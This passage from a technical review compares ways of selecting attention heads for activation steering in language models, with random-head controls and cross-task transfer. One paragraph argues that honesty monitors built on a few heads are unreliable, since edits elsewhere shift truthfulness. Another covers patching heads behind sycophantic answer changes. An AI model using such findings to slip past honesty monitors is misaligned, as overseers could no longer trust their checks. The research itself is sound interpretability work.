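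The closest evidence on the word itself comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to the residual stream at one layer. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained vector favored "To" above every other token, mostly at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favored word was "Step". Adding it to the prompt did better than the vector when the model always chose its most probable token, as it does in the COMPASS experiments.

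The 75% figure doesn't apply directly here, because Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors and used different prompts. But COMPASS explicitly selects heads that favor common openings of correct answers, and Dutta and colleagues didn't test an unedited model whose answer starts with "To". Until someone does, the most likely explanation is that most of the gains on Llama come from the opening word and the short derivation it leads to.

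The other controls don't rule this out. Reversing the offsets lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 82.9% to 46.8%, well below its unedited score, as expected if the reversed edit pushed the model toward bare answers. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the selected heads edited, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers edited, and 40.8% with no edit. Random heads would also do worse if the gain came only from favoring "To". MATH-500 is also a poor test because Llama's gain there was the smallest of the nine in the table, and with 500 problems each score has a standard error of about two points.

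Editing only the best-ranked head raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, while editing all eight raised it to 83.7%. Dutta and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is concentrated in very few heads. But they kept $\alpha$ fixed, so editing fewer heads also made the total offset smaller, and a larger offset on the one head might have closed some of the gap.

The same heads and offsets also worked on new problems. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, Llama's score rose from 60.4% to 71.1% and Qwen's from 65.6% to 80.4%. On the harder competition problems of HARP, Qwen gained almost 14 points, but Llama gained only 1.2 while writing about twice as much. The "To" explanation would also predict this pattern, because getting a model to explain itself should help on any problem it can solve in writing.

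### Secure code: probe rank against knockout

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, directly compared probes with knockouts on a behavior that doesn't depend on one opening word. They studied five kinds of security flaw in Python code written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including unsafe deserialization, where a program loads outside data in a way that lets an attacker run code. They sampled programs from the model, labeled them with CodeQL, an automatic code analyzer, and built 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs.

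For each flaw, they trained a probe on every head's average output over the program. They then knocked heads out one at a time while feeding the model both programs in a pair. With $\ell(r)$ for the average log-probability per token of program $r$, and $\ell_{-h}(r)$ for the same quantity with head $h$ set to zero, the head's effect is the average over pairs of

$$\left[\ell_{-h}(r_{\text{safe}})-\ell_{-h}(r_{\text{vuln}})\right]-\left[\ell(r_{\text{safe}})-\ell(r_{\text{vuln}})\right]$$

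If the safe program's lead falls from 0.10 to 0.04 without the head, the effect is −0.06, so the head favors safe code.

A head's rank by probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of knocking it out. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.07 and 0.02 for every flaw, and the head with the largest effect never ranked higher than 64th by probe accuracy.

Two features of the test weaken this evidence. The knockouts covered only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, so they can't show whether these heads matter more than the other 768. The narrow range of probe accuracy also makes a correlation hard to find. For flaws in checking security certificates, 960 of the 1,024 heads had probes at least 65% accurate, and for path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) none did. The second problem is that the correlation used the signed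 effect. If accurate probes tended to find heads with strong effects in both directions, those effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero.

Yan and Yao then added mean-difference offsets, pointing from vulnerable to safe code, in three places: the heads with the best probes, the heads with the strongest safety-promoting knockout effects, and the whole residual stream at the layer with the best probe. Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of programs with the flaw, followed by a joint score, which is the product of the share of working programs and the share without the flaw. The last column shows DuoSteer, their two-direction method.

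| Flaw | No edit | Whole layer | Probe-ranked heads | Causal heads | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 48.9 | 28.6 / 50.0 | 34.3 / 50.6 | 27.1 / 39.6 | 30.0 / 43.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 40.7 | 23.5 / 57.0 | 52.9 / 42.4 | 17.6 / 64.6 | 3.9 / 79.1 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 12.5 | 51.0 / 12.5 | 45.1 / 14.0 | 33.3 / 6.5 | 37.2 / 17.2 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 / 38.8 | 2.0 / 55.7 | 9.8 / 49.8 | 7.8 / 56.0 | 7.8 / 56.0 |
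| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 20.8 | 39.2 / 42.9 | 23.5 / 54.0 | 19.6 / 44.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 32.3 | 28.9 / 43.6 | 33.1 / 42.2 | 21.1 / 42.2 | 15.8 / 57.9 |

Editing the causal heads, which were chosen by knockout, halved the average flaw rate to 21.1%, while editing the probe-ranked heads lowered it only to 33.1%. But editing the causal heads also made the model write more programs that didn't work. On the joint score, the two kinds of heads had the same average, though probe-ranked heads scored higher on three of the five flaws. Editing a whole layer did slightly better than either.

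These are also best-case figures, because Yan and Yao tried many combinations of strength and number of heads for each method and flaw, then reported the one with the highest joint score on the test questions themselves. There were 70 questions for path traversal and 51 for each other flaw, so the result for one program can change a percentage by up to two points.

### DuoSteer: separate heads for safety and correctness

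DuoSteer tries to recover the lost correctness with a second offset. Yan and Yao collected about 400 pairs of programs for each flaw in which both programs were safe but only one worked. The mean difference between them gives a correctness direction that is largely separate from safety. A second round of knockouts picks the heads for it:

$$z_t^h\leftarrow z_t^h+\alpha_s\frac{v_{\text{safe}}^h}{\sigma^h}+\alpha_c\frac{v_{\text{correct}}^h}{\sigma^h}$$

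The safety term applies only at the safety heads and the correctness term only at the correctness heads, so a head on both lists gets both terms. The overlap ranged from 2 of 32 heads for certificate checks to 25 of 64 for unsafe deserialization.

DuoSteer's best result was on deserialization, where the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero and the share of working programs rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. But on path traversal, its joint score was lower than the unedited model's. The gains in joint score were statistically significant for three of the five flaws. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer improved the joint score for all five flaws, but most of those gains were too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

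Choosing the settings on separate data reduced DuoSteer's average joint score only from 57.9 to 55.0, so tuning on the test questions doesn't explain most of its lead over the unedited model. Yan and Yao did this check only for DuoSteer, so the comparison between probe-ranked and causal heads still uses settings tuned on the test questions. On deserialization, DuoSteer raised the joint score by 73 points in the main experiment, where the model always chose the most probable token, but by 30 points when the model sampled its tokens.

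GPT-4.1 was used to judge which programs worked, and unit tests for three of the flaws mostly gave the same results. On deserialization, the share of Llama's programs that passed every test rose from 62.7% to 88.2%. On cross-site scripting, it fell from 86.3% to 78.4%, so the second offset didn't fully prevent the loss of working programs that came with making the code safer.

Yan and Yao also tried a single direction from vulnerable, broken programs to safe, working ones. It scored below DuoSteer on every flaw, which supports treating safety and function as separate goals. This comparison doesn't show that DuoSteer needs knockout to choose its heads, since two separate offsets might also work well when applied to heads ranked by probes.

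### What each criterion measures

Some criteria are specific to one kind of edit. For example, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) ranks heads by how much steering risks diverting their attention. It found that steering was stronger at the heads selected this way than at the heads that best separated the target concept. The table covers the more general criteria and COMPASS.

| Criterion | Data needed | Cost | What a high score means |
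|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (ITI) | Labeled examples | One forward pass per example and one small classifier per head | The head's output contains information that predicts the label |
| Learned norm (LoFiT) | Training examples for the task | One training run over all heads | Rescaling the head helps the model fit the examples |
| Learned gate (causal head gating) | Training examples for the task | Two fits of all the gates, ideally repeated | The task suffers when the gate closes |
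| Knockout | Examples with a measurable output | One forward pass per head per example | Removing the head changes the output, after any self-repair |
| Activation patching | Matched pairs of prompts | One forward pass per head per pair | The head passes on a difference between the prompts that changes the output |
| Path patching | Matched pairs of prompts | At least one forward pass per head per pair | The same, but only through routes that bypass other heads |
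| Attribution patching | Matched pairs of prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, for all heads | Patching the head would change the output if the model responded linearly |
| Gradient times activation | Examples with a measurable output | One forward and one backward pass per example, for all heads | Slightly rescaling the head would change the output |
| Direct logit attribution | Prompts and a target token | One forward pass per prompt, for all heads | The head's output favors the token directly, ignoring later layers |
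| COMPASS score | Problems with answers that can be graded | One graded run over the problems, plus tuning of layers and strength | An offset at the head would directly favor the usual openings of right answers |

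## Selected heads against random heads

An experimenter can test a ranking of heads by applying the same edit to an equal number of randomly drawn heads and checking whether the selected heads do better. One random draw isn't enough, because it may include good heads by luck. If the selected heads are no better than random ones, they will still beat all of $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 33% for two sets and just under 5% for twenty. Heads drawn from the whole model may also sit at different depths from the selected heads, so a difference in results could come from the layers rather than the heads.

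### Trained offsets on random heads

Yin and colleagues trained offsets in the same way on four sets of heads, each containing about 3% of the model's heads: a random set, the heads with the largest offsets, the heads with ITI's most accurate probes, and the heads LoFiT selects by scaling. The TruthfulQA scores are MC1.

| Model and test | Random | Largest offsets | ITI | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
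| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 55.2% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 65.2% | 71.0% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 86.0% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 52.3% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 71.9% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 88.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 54.3% | 40.1% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 67.1% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
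| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 90.7% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Average | 69.4% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 73.4% |

The heads LoFiT selects beat random heads in eight of the nine comparisons, by four points on average. The unedited models average 38.5% on the same tests. Training offsets on random heads raises that average by 31 points, about 89% of the 35-point gain from training them on LoFiT's heads.

LoFiT's heads beat random heads by an average of 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but by only half a point on CLUTRR. In Llama 2-13B, random heads did slightly better than LoFiT's on CLUTRR (90.7% against 89.7%), and they beat ITI's heads on CLUTRR in all three models. With 450 test questions, each CLUTRR score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the CLUTRR differences are too small to interpret.

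Selecting heads by a ranking can also work worse than selecting them at random. The heads with the largest offsets beat random heads in eight comparisons, but on TruthfulQA in Llama 2-13B they scored 14 points lower, which canceled nearly all of their average advantage.

The LoFiT scores average two seeds. If the random scores do too, they cover at most two random sets per model and test, which is too few to show how much random sets differ. Random heads scored only 46.6% on TruthfulQA in Llama 2-7B, against about 55% in the other two models, so the largest gap in the table could partly reflect an unlucky draw. But Yin and colleagues did report the strongest random baseline they tried, a uniform draw. Drawing equal numbers of heads from every layer did worse, as did drawing more heads from important layers, so LoFiT's lead probably doesn't come just from picking the right layers.

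### The same random heads with better vectors

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared selected and random heads in Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA, first with ITI's vectors and then with vectors they trained. Following ITI, they picked the 16 of 1,024 heads with the most accurate probes and added mean-difference offsets to them. They then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed offsets for those heads in the same way, and tried a range of strengths.

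Applying ITI's vectors to the probe-selected heads gave much higher True×Info scores than applying them to random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the ranking argument above, beating 16 random sets gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the much smaller figure must depend on further assumptions about how the scores vary. On its own, the comparison looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

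Wang and Veitch suspected a simpler cause. Random heads might fail because ITI gives them bad offset vectors, even if better vectors would work there. ITI ranks heads and computes their vectors from the same activations. If a probe can't distinguish true from false answers at some head, the head's average outputs for the two are probably close together, and the difference between them is mostly noise. ITI scales that difference to a standard length, so the head's output gets a full-sized shift in a more or less arbitrary direction.

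To find better vectors, they turned the true and false answers into 6,560 training pairs and used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. With $p$ for the edited model and $p_0$ for the original, training minimizes

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{p(y_i^+\mid q_i)}{p_0(y_i^+\mid q_i)}-\log\frac{p(y_i^-\mid q_i)}{p_0(y_i^-\mid q_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

(The paper prints "argmax", but the expression is a squared distance from a target, so training must minimize it.) DPO gives an edit more reward the more strongly it favors the true answer. IPO sets a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the difference between the two logarithms and penalizes both overshooting and falling short. If an edit doubles the true answer's probability and halves the false one's, the difference is 1.39. With $\tau=0.5$ the target is 1 and the penalty is 0.15, while with $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 and the penalty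 is 13.1. Wang and Veitch tried five values of $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

In each edited layer, the edit adds a vector to the residual stream after attention:

$$\tilde{x}_t\leftarrow\tilde{x}_t+(a\cdot z_t)\sum_{h\in S}W_O^h\,b^h$$

$S$ is the set of chosen heads in the layer, and $b^h$ is a trained vector that serves as head $h$'s offset. The strength is now the dot product of another trained vector, $a$, with $z_t$, the concatenated outputs of the layer's heads. The edit can therefore vary in strength and reverse direction from one token to the next.

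Trained edits on the 16 probe-selected heads far outperformed ITI and did about as well as a trained edit on all the heads. But trained edits on random heads were often just as effective, even though ITI's vectors had done so poorly on those same heads.

Sixteen heads might give training a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained an edit on each of 24 single heads drawn at random. Five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads, although none of the five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work this well (with a 95% interval from roughly 70 to 430), which is far too many for any one of them to be the place where the model handles truth. The other 19 edits fell short, so the choice of head matters for a single-head edit.

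The probe-selected heads kept a slight lead over random heads on multiple-choice scores after training. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have a special role in the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, though not in the text it writes. They caution that even this isn't rigorous evidence of localization.

### How local is the trained edit?

Wang and Veitch restrict $b$ to the chosen heads but leave $a$ free, so the strength of the edit can depend on any head in the layer. Take a layer with two heads that each output two numbers, and let $S$ contain only head 1. Training could set $a=(0,0,1,-1)$, which gives head 1 no weight, so the strength of the edit to head 1 would depend only on head 2's output. If head 2 outputs (0.6, 0.2), the strength is 0.4 and the edit adds $0.4\,W_O^1b^1$.

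For a single head in Alpaca-7B, $b$ has 128 numbers and $a$ has 4,096. About 97% of the trained numbers are therefore in $a$, which determines when and how strongly the edit applies, based on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Choosing a random head in this experiment means choosing a random place to write to the residual stream, but the edit can still use information from any informative head in the same layer.

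Wang and Veitch mention that they could have used a constant strength, but they chose the flexible version to get close to the best edit at each location. A stricter test would hold the strength constant or restrict $a$ to the same heads as $b$. LoFiT's offsets already have constant strength, and random heads gave most of the gain there too, so the free $a$ can't be the only reason that random heads work. The free $a$ may help explain why random heads often matched selected heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment but stayed four points below them in LoFiT's.

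Wang and Veitch measure success against an edit on all the heads. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, but it is a rank-1 LoRA on the output projections. It trains 262,144 numbers across 32 layers, about 0.004% of the model, and leaves the MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices frozen. More extensive fine-tuning might do better than any of these edits, though the room for improvement may be small, since Wang and Veitch report a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers. The choice of standard doesn't affect the comparison between selected and random heads.

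### Random heads in instruction following and safety

Zeng and colleagues used random heads as a control in their work on conflicts between developer and user instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing a random half of all the heads raised the share of responses that followed the developer from 8% to 62%. Editing the heads selected by direct logit attribution raised it to 82%.

Editing random heads also made outputs collapse about 17 times as often as editing the selected heads. An output counts as collapsed if the same five-token sequence appears in it more than twice. Collapses were still rare, at 0.35% of outputs with random heads and 0.02% with selected heads. Editing only the heads that the ranking had rejected gave a rate of 0.38%, so the collapses seem to come from editing heads outside the selected set.

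The 62% is harder to interpret, because a random half of the heads should contain about half of the selected ones. The two sets may also differ in size, since the method selects different heads for every prompt. The control shows that the selected heads work better and more cleanly than a random half, but it doesn't show how well the same number of randomly chosen unselected heads would work.

*Soteria*, a method described in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), edits heads that it links to harmful output. The thesis describes the effect of editing random heads as marginal, which fits the results for Qwen. In Llama, however, editing random heads lowered the harmfulness score on MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, from 0.44 to 0.29 in mid-resource languages. Editing the heads Soteria selected lowered the score further, but the drop of about a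 third from random heads is still substantial.

### Random heads in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often confuse left with right or above with below. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) looked for the heads responsible for these judgments in three small models. They made pairs of images in which two objects swap places, and ranked the heads by activation patching between the images in each pair. They then edited only the highest-ranked heads: one in Gemma3-4B, seven in Ministral3-3B and twelve in InternVL3.5-4B.

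Their edit amplifies what the head already outputs:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\bigl[(z-\mu)\cdot v\bigr]\,v$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output, and $v$ is the mean-difference direction between opposite answers such as "left" and "right", scaled to length one. Suppose $v$ is (0.8, 0.6) and the output differs from its average by (0.2, 0.15). The difference along $v$ is 0.25. With $\alpha=2.75$, the value Stöhr and colleagues used, the edit adds 0.69 along $v$, making the difference 3.75 times as large. If the difference is negative on the next image, the edit makes it more negative.

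For the control, they drew the same number of heads at random with five different seeds and kept $\alpha$ the same.

| Model | Heads edited | Accuracy change, selected heads | Accuracy change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 of 272 | +7.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 of 832 | +6.5 points | −0.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 of 1,152 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |

Editing random heads didn't help here, although Stöhr and colleagues had tuned $\alpha$ on the selected heads and didn't retune it for the random ones. The choice of edit mattered as much as the choice of heads. Adding an ITI-style fixed offset to the selected heads slightly lowered the average score in all three models. Since "left" and "right" are each correct half the time, a fixed offset can do little more than correct a bias toward one answer.

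Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, got the opposite result with a different edit. They made 12 versions of a ranking of Qwen3-VL-8B's heads by how much attention each head pays to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 heads from each version. The model answered four-option questions about a grid of four photos while the edit forced the chosen heads to attend to one photo. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photo, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

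Each of the 12 selected sets was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. No selected set steered significantly better than its random sets. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. An experimenter who drew only one random set could have reached very different conclusions depending on the draw, so controls with only one or two draws should be treated with caution.

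### Why the controls disagree

The table lists the edits roughly from most to least dependent on what the head already outputs.

| Test | Edit | Scoring | Result with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stöhr and colleagues | Amplifies the head's own signal | Two options | No gain |
| Wang and Veitch, ITI's vectors | Mean-difference offset | Written answers | Much worse than selected heads |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed multipliers on the values a head reads | Written answers, checked by a program | 72% of the gain, with half of all heads |
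| Yin and colleagues | Trained offset | Multiple choice and exact match | 89% of the gain |
| Wang and Veitch, trained vectors | Trained vector, with strength set by the whole layer | Written answers | Often as good as selected heads |
| Kadir and Sonntag | Forces attention onto one photo | Four options | As good as selected heads |

Amplifying a head's signal helps only if the signal is useful, so this edit should fail on random heads. Adding an offset computed from the head's own averages should fail for the same reason, which fits the ablation by Dutta and colleagues, where mean-difference offsets on random heads barely improved math scores. A trained vector can be useful even if the head's own outputs contain nothing relevant. Forcing attention onto the right photo adds even more outside information, because it gives the model a strong hint about which photo is relevant.

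The source of an edit's variation matters more than whether the edit varies with the text. Stöhr and colleagues' edit and Wang and Veitch's trained edit both adapt to each input, but Stöhr and colleagues' uses only the output of the edited head, while Wang and Veitch's uses the output of the whole layer.

Geometry helps explain why trained vectors work in so many places. Each head in Llama 2-7B can write to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If that subspace were oriented at random, the best offset at one head would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{128/4096}=0.18$ with any given target vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Sixteen heads together would reach about 0.71, and 32 could match the target exactly if it didn't matter which layer each head's contribution entered. LoFiT edits 32 heads in this model, so a random set of that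 size has enough dimensions to produce almost any constant vector.

A single head would have to add a vector almost six times as long as the target to move equally far in the target's direction, and most of that vector would point in other directions. This fits Wang and Veitch's results, in which most single heads fell short and single-head edits needed a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for editing all the heads.

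How answers are scored accounts for only some of the remaining disagreement. Wang and Veitch's selected heads stayed ahead of random heads only on multiple choice, and LoFiT's largest average lead was also on a multiple-choice test. But LoFiT's heads were up to nine points ahead on MQuAKE, where the model has to write the answer.

The amount of training data may also matter. Wang and Veitch trained on 60% of TruthfulQA's questions, and Yin and colleagues on about 40%, with only 134 examples for MQuAKE. Choosing heads well might help most when there is little data to learn the vectors from. If so, the gap between selected and random heads should shrink as the training data increases, which could be tested by training on both with increasing amounts of data.

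Selected and random heads can also perform equally well because the edit has little effect on any of them. *ChainSearch* (2026) steered a model's reasoning on a synthetic search task and chose heads by how well a mean-difference direction separated good examples from bad. On 512 test problems, these heads had no consistent advantage over random ones. Reversing the direction also made no consistent difference, so steering had hardly any benefit that a better choice of heads could increase.

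### A good place to edit, or the place where the behavior is?

A successful edit shows that changing the selected heads can change the behavior. If the edit also beats a fair random control, the heads are a good place to edit. Neither result shows that the unedited model relies on those heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) made a similar point about MLP layers. Researchers often edited a layer to check a claim that it stored a fact, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be in that layer or that no other layer would have worked better.

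Testing whether a model relies on certain heads requires disrupting them and comparing the damage with that from disrupting random heads. Kadir and Sonntag did this by stopping their selected heads from attending to the image. For two of the 12 sets, the probability of the right answer fell by about 12 percentage points, while disrupting matched random sets had almost no effect. The model therefore relies on these heads, but steering it through them worked no better than steering it through random heads.

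In Stöhr and colleagues' models, the selected heads were both good places to edit and necessary for judging left and right. Replacing the outputs of about 1% of the heads with their averages removed at least 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer over its opposite. When heads were replaced in random order, the same loss required replacing 25% to 50% of them, depending on the model. But the important heads couldn't make these judgments alone. When Stöhr and colleagues kept only those heads and replaced all the others, the preference also disappeared, and they had to keep at least 70% of the heads to recover even half of it.

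For truthfulness, the random controls are much weaker evidence about location. Wang and Veitch conclude that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", which goes further than their experiment supports. A trained edit at a random head could push the model toward true answers even if the original model distinguishes true from false somewhere else. Equal results at random heads therefore remove a reason to believe that truthfulness is located in the probe-selected heads, but they don't show that it isn't. A more direct test would be to disrupt the probe-selected heads and compare the loss of truthfulness with the loss from disrupting random heads.

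Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring a model's honesty through a few heads would be unreliable, because edits at unrelated heads can change how truthful the answers are. Some of those edits might still affect monitored heads in later layers, which receive the altered residual stream, but they would not affect monitored heads in earlier layers at the token where the edit happens.

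## How far selected heads are shared across tasks and models

Finding a good set of heads takes labeled data and computing time, so it would help if one set could be reused for several tasks or models. To find out, one can measure how much the selected heads overlap across training runs, tasks and models, and test whether an edit still works on heads selected for another task or model. Overlap alone doesn't show whether reuse works. Trained offsets get most of their gain even on random heads, so a reused set could do well without containing any of the heads that would have been selected for the new task.

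### Measuring overlap

Yin and colleagues compare the LoFiT heads selected in two runs, $T_i$ and $T_j$, with

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|}$$

They call this Jaccard similarity, but it is the number of shared heads divided by the size of one set. True Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined, which gives a lower figure. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $p$ of their heads, their true Jaccard similarity is $p/(2-p)$. For example, two sets of 30 heads with 10 in common share a third of their heads, but they contain 50 distinct heads, so their true Jaccard similarity is 10/50, or 0.2.

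Some overlap also arises by chance. Two random sets of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $K^2/N$ heads on average. In Llama 2-7B, that is one head for sets of 32 and nine for sets of 96. An overlap of ten heads would therefore be far above chance for sets of 32 but close to chance for sets of 96.

When Yin and colleagues ran LoFiT twice on the same task with different random seeds, it selected approximately the same heads. Causal head gating was much less stable in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, where few heads supported syntax or commonsense questions in all ten runs. The difference may come from how far each method moves from the original model. LoFiT's scaling vectors start near zero and often change little, so their ranking may depend mostly on the original model's gradients, which don't vary with the seed. Causal head gating pushes gates fully open or closed, which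 can force a choice between interchangeable heads. If so, LoFiT's stability doesn't mean that only the heads it selects would work. Yin and colleagues also compared only two seeds, and drawing new training examples would be a harder test.

### Heads for different tasks

The sets of heads LoFiT selected for different tasks had less than a third of their heads in common in all three models, though more than chance would predict. In Gemma-7B and Llama 2-7B, the learning rate and penalty used to select heads differed between tasks, which could have contributed to the low overlap. But both were the same for TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR in Llama 2-13B, where the overlap was also low.

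Each task's heads clustered in a few neighboring layers. In the two Llama 2 models, the clusters for different tasks were at clearly different depths, while Gemma-7B had a different pattern. Yin and colleagues measured these differences with the earth mover distance, which is the average number of layers heads would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one set has half its heads in layer 10 and half in layer 12, and another has all of them in layer 12, the distance is one layer. Some tasks' sets were further from each other than from a random set.

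To test directly whether tasks can share heads, Yin and colleagues trained offsets for each task on the heads that LoFiT had selected for another. On TruthfulQA, this lowered MC1 by as much as 10 points compared with using the task's own heads. MQuAKE scores also fell consistently. CLUTRR scores changed little, since the choice of heads mattered less on that task, where random heads had done almost as well as LoFiT's.

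In Llama 2-13B, heads selected for some other tasks did worse on TruthfulQA than random heads, which scored 54.3%. The clustering may explain this, because a random set has heads throughout the model and some will probably be at a useful depth, while another task's heads may nearly all be in the wrong layers. If so, the low scores would reflect the choice of layers more than the functions of individual heads.

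Other behaviors share many more heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of misleading cue that lead a model to abandon a correct multiple-choice answer: a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", a made-up earlier reply presented as the model's own, a true but irrelevant remark about a wrong option, and an earlier copy of the question paired with a wrong answer. They patched each head with its activation from the same question without the cue, ranked the heads by how many answers each corrected, and then patched the top eight together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this corrected 69% to 92% of the held-out errors across the four cue types, while random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%.

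Gupta and colleagues also left one cue type out when choosing the heads. In the two models they tested this way, the chosen heads still corrected 60% to 98% of the errors caused by the omitted type. Patching heads from the same circuit also reversed 44% of the cases in Llama-3.1-8B, and 75% in Gemma-2-2b, where the model retracted a correct answer after a user challenged it. But the circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy when models wrote free-form answers.

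Some tasks share only some of their heads. In Yan and Yao's work on code, the overlap between safety and correctness heads varied widely between security flaws. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) scored heads by how much they retrieve information from a long text. Most real tasks had similar scores to their synthetic versions, but question answering and citing documents relied on partly different heads. In contrast, an exploratory 2026 search of one chat model found almost entirely separate components for sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness, with Jaccard similarities of at most 0.08. Tasks seem to share more heads when they require the same processing step, which may not be clear from their names or subject matter.

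### Moving a direction between tasks

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this with three tasks that look very different but have the same structure, in which the model must detect whether a representation has diverged from the current state of the world. In the belief task, a character sees where an object is and may or may not see it move, and the model must say where the character thinks it is. In the photograph task, someone takes a picture before or after the object moves. In the code task, a Python program changes one list, and the model must give a value from a second list. The second list keeps the old value if it is a copy but gets the new one if it is an alias, another name for the same list.

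Sahin and colleagues used activation patching to measure how each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct affects this step. The effects were similar across tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Within the belief task, however, the heads that detected divergence were mostly different from the later heads that retrieved the answer, with only five heads in both sets.

For the transfer test, they edited 22 divergence heads selected on the belief task. With $d_h^S$ for a head's mean difference between non-diverged and diverged prompts in the source task, and $d_h^T$ for the same difference in the target task, the edit at the last prompt token is

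$$z^h\leftarrow z^h+\alpha\,s\,\lVert d_h^T\rVert\frac{d_h^S}{\lVert d_h^S\rVert}$$

The direction comes from the source task and is scaled to a length set by the target task. The sign $s$ is +1 for a diverged prompt and −1 otherwise, so a positive $\alpha$ always pushes toward the opposite answer. The table shows how much the model's preference between the two answers shifts, beyond the shift from random directions of the same length. Each figure is a percentage of the shift produced by the target task's own direction.

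| Prompts tested | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the belief directions did. Reversing the sign reversed the effect on belief prompts. Giving each head another head's direction, with the lengths unchanged, almost eliminated the effect, so the direction must match the head even when it comes from a different task.

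Each task's own directions also had an advantage, because Sahin and colleagues tested them on the same prompts they had used to compute them. The transfer between tasks is therefore good evidence that the tasks share a signal at these heads. It is weaker evidence that an edit made for one task can be reused on another, since the edit needs activations from the target task to set its length and the right sign for each prompt. The test had random directions as a control but not random heads, so it doesn't show whether the 22 heads are better places to edit than others.

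### Why head numbers don't match between separately trained models

Researchers identify a head by its layer and its number within the layer, but the number is arbitrary. Each layer adds up its heads' contributions, so their order makes no difference:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^h z_t^h=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^{\pi(h)}z_t^{\pi(h)}$$

Here $\pi$ is any reordering of the heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the layer computes the same function as long as each head's four weight matrices move together. *LEMON* (2026) points out that in models with grouped-query attention, a head can be swapped only with others in its group. Whole groups could also be swapped. Layers can't be reordered like this, but the same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 14, for example, is near the middle of a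 32-layer model and near the end of a 16-layer one.

Even if heads in two models were matched correctly, an offset couldn't be copied from one to the other. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing a head's $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and its $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$ changes the head output from $z$ to $Mz$ but leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged. If two equivalent heads output the same two numbers in opposite orders, an offset of (0.8, 0.6) in one would have to become (0.6, 0.8) in the other. Separately trained models can also represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream.

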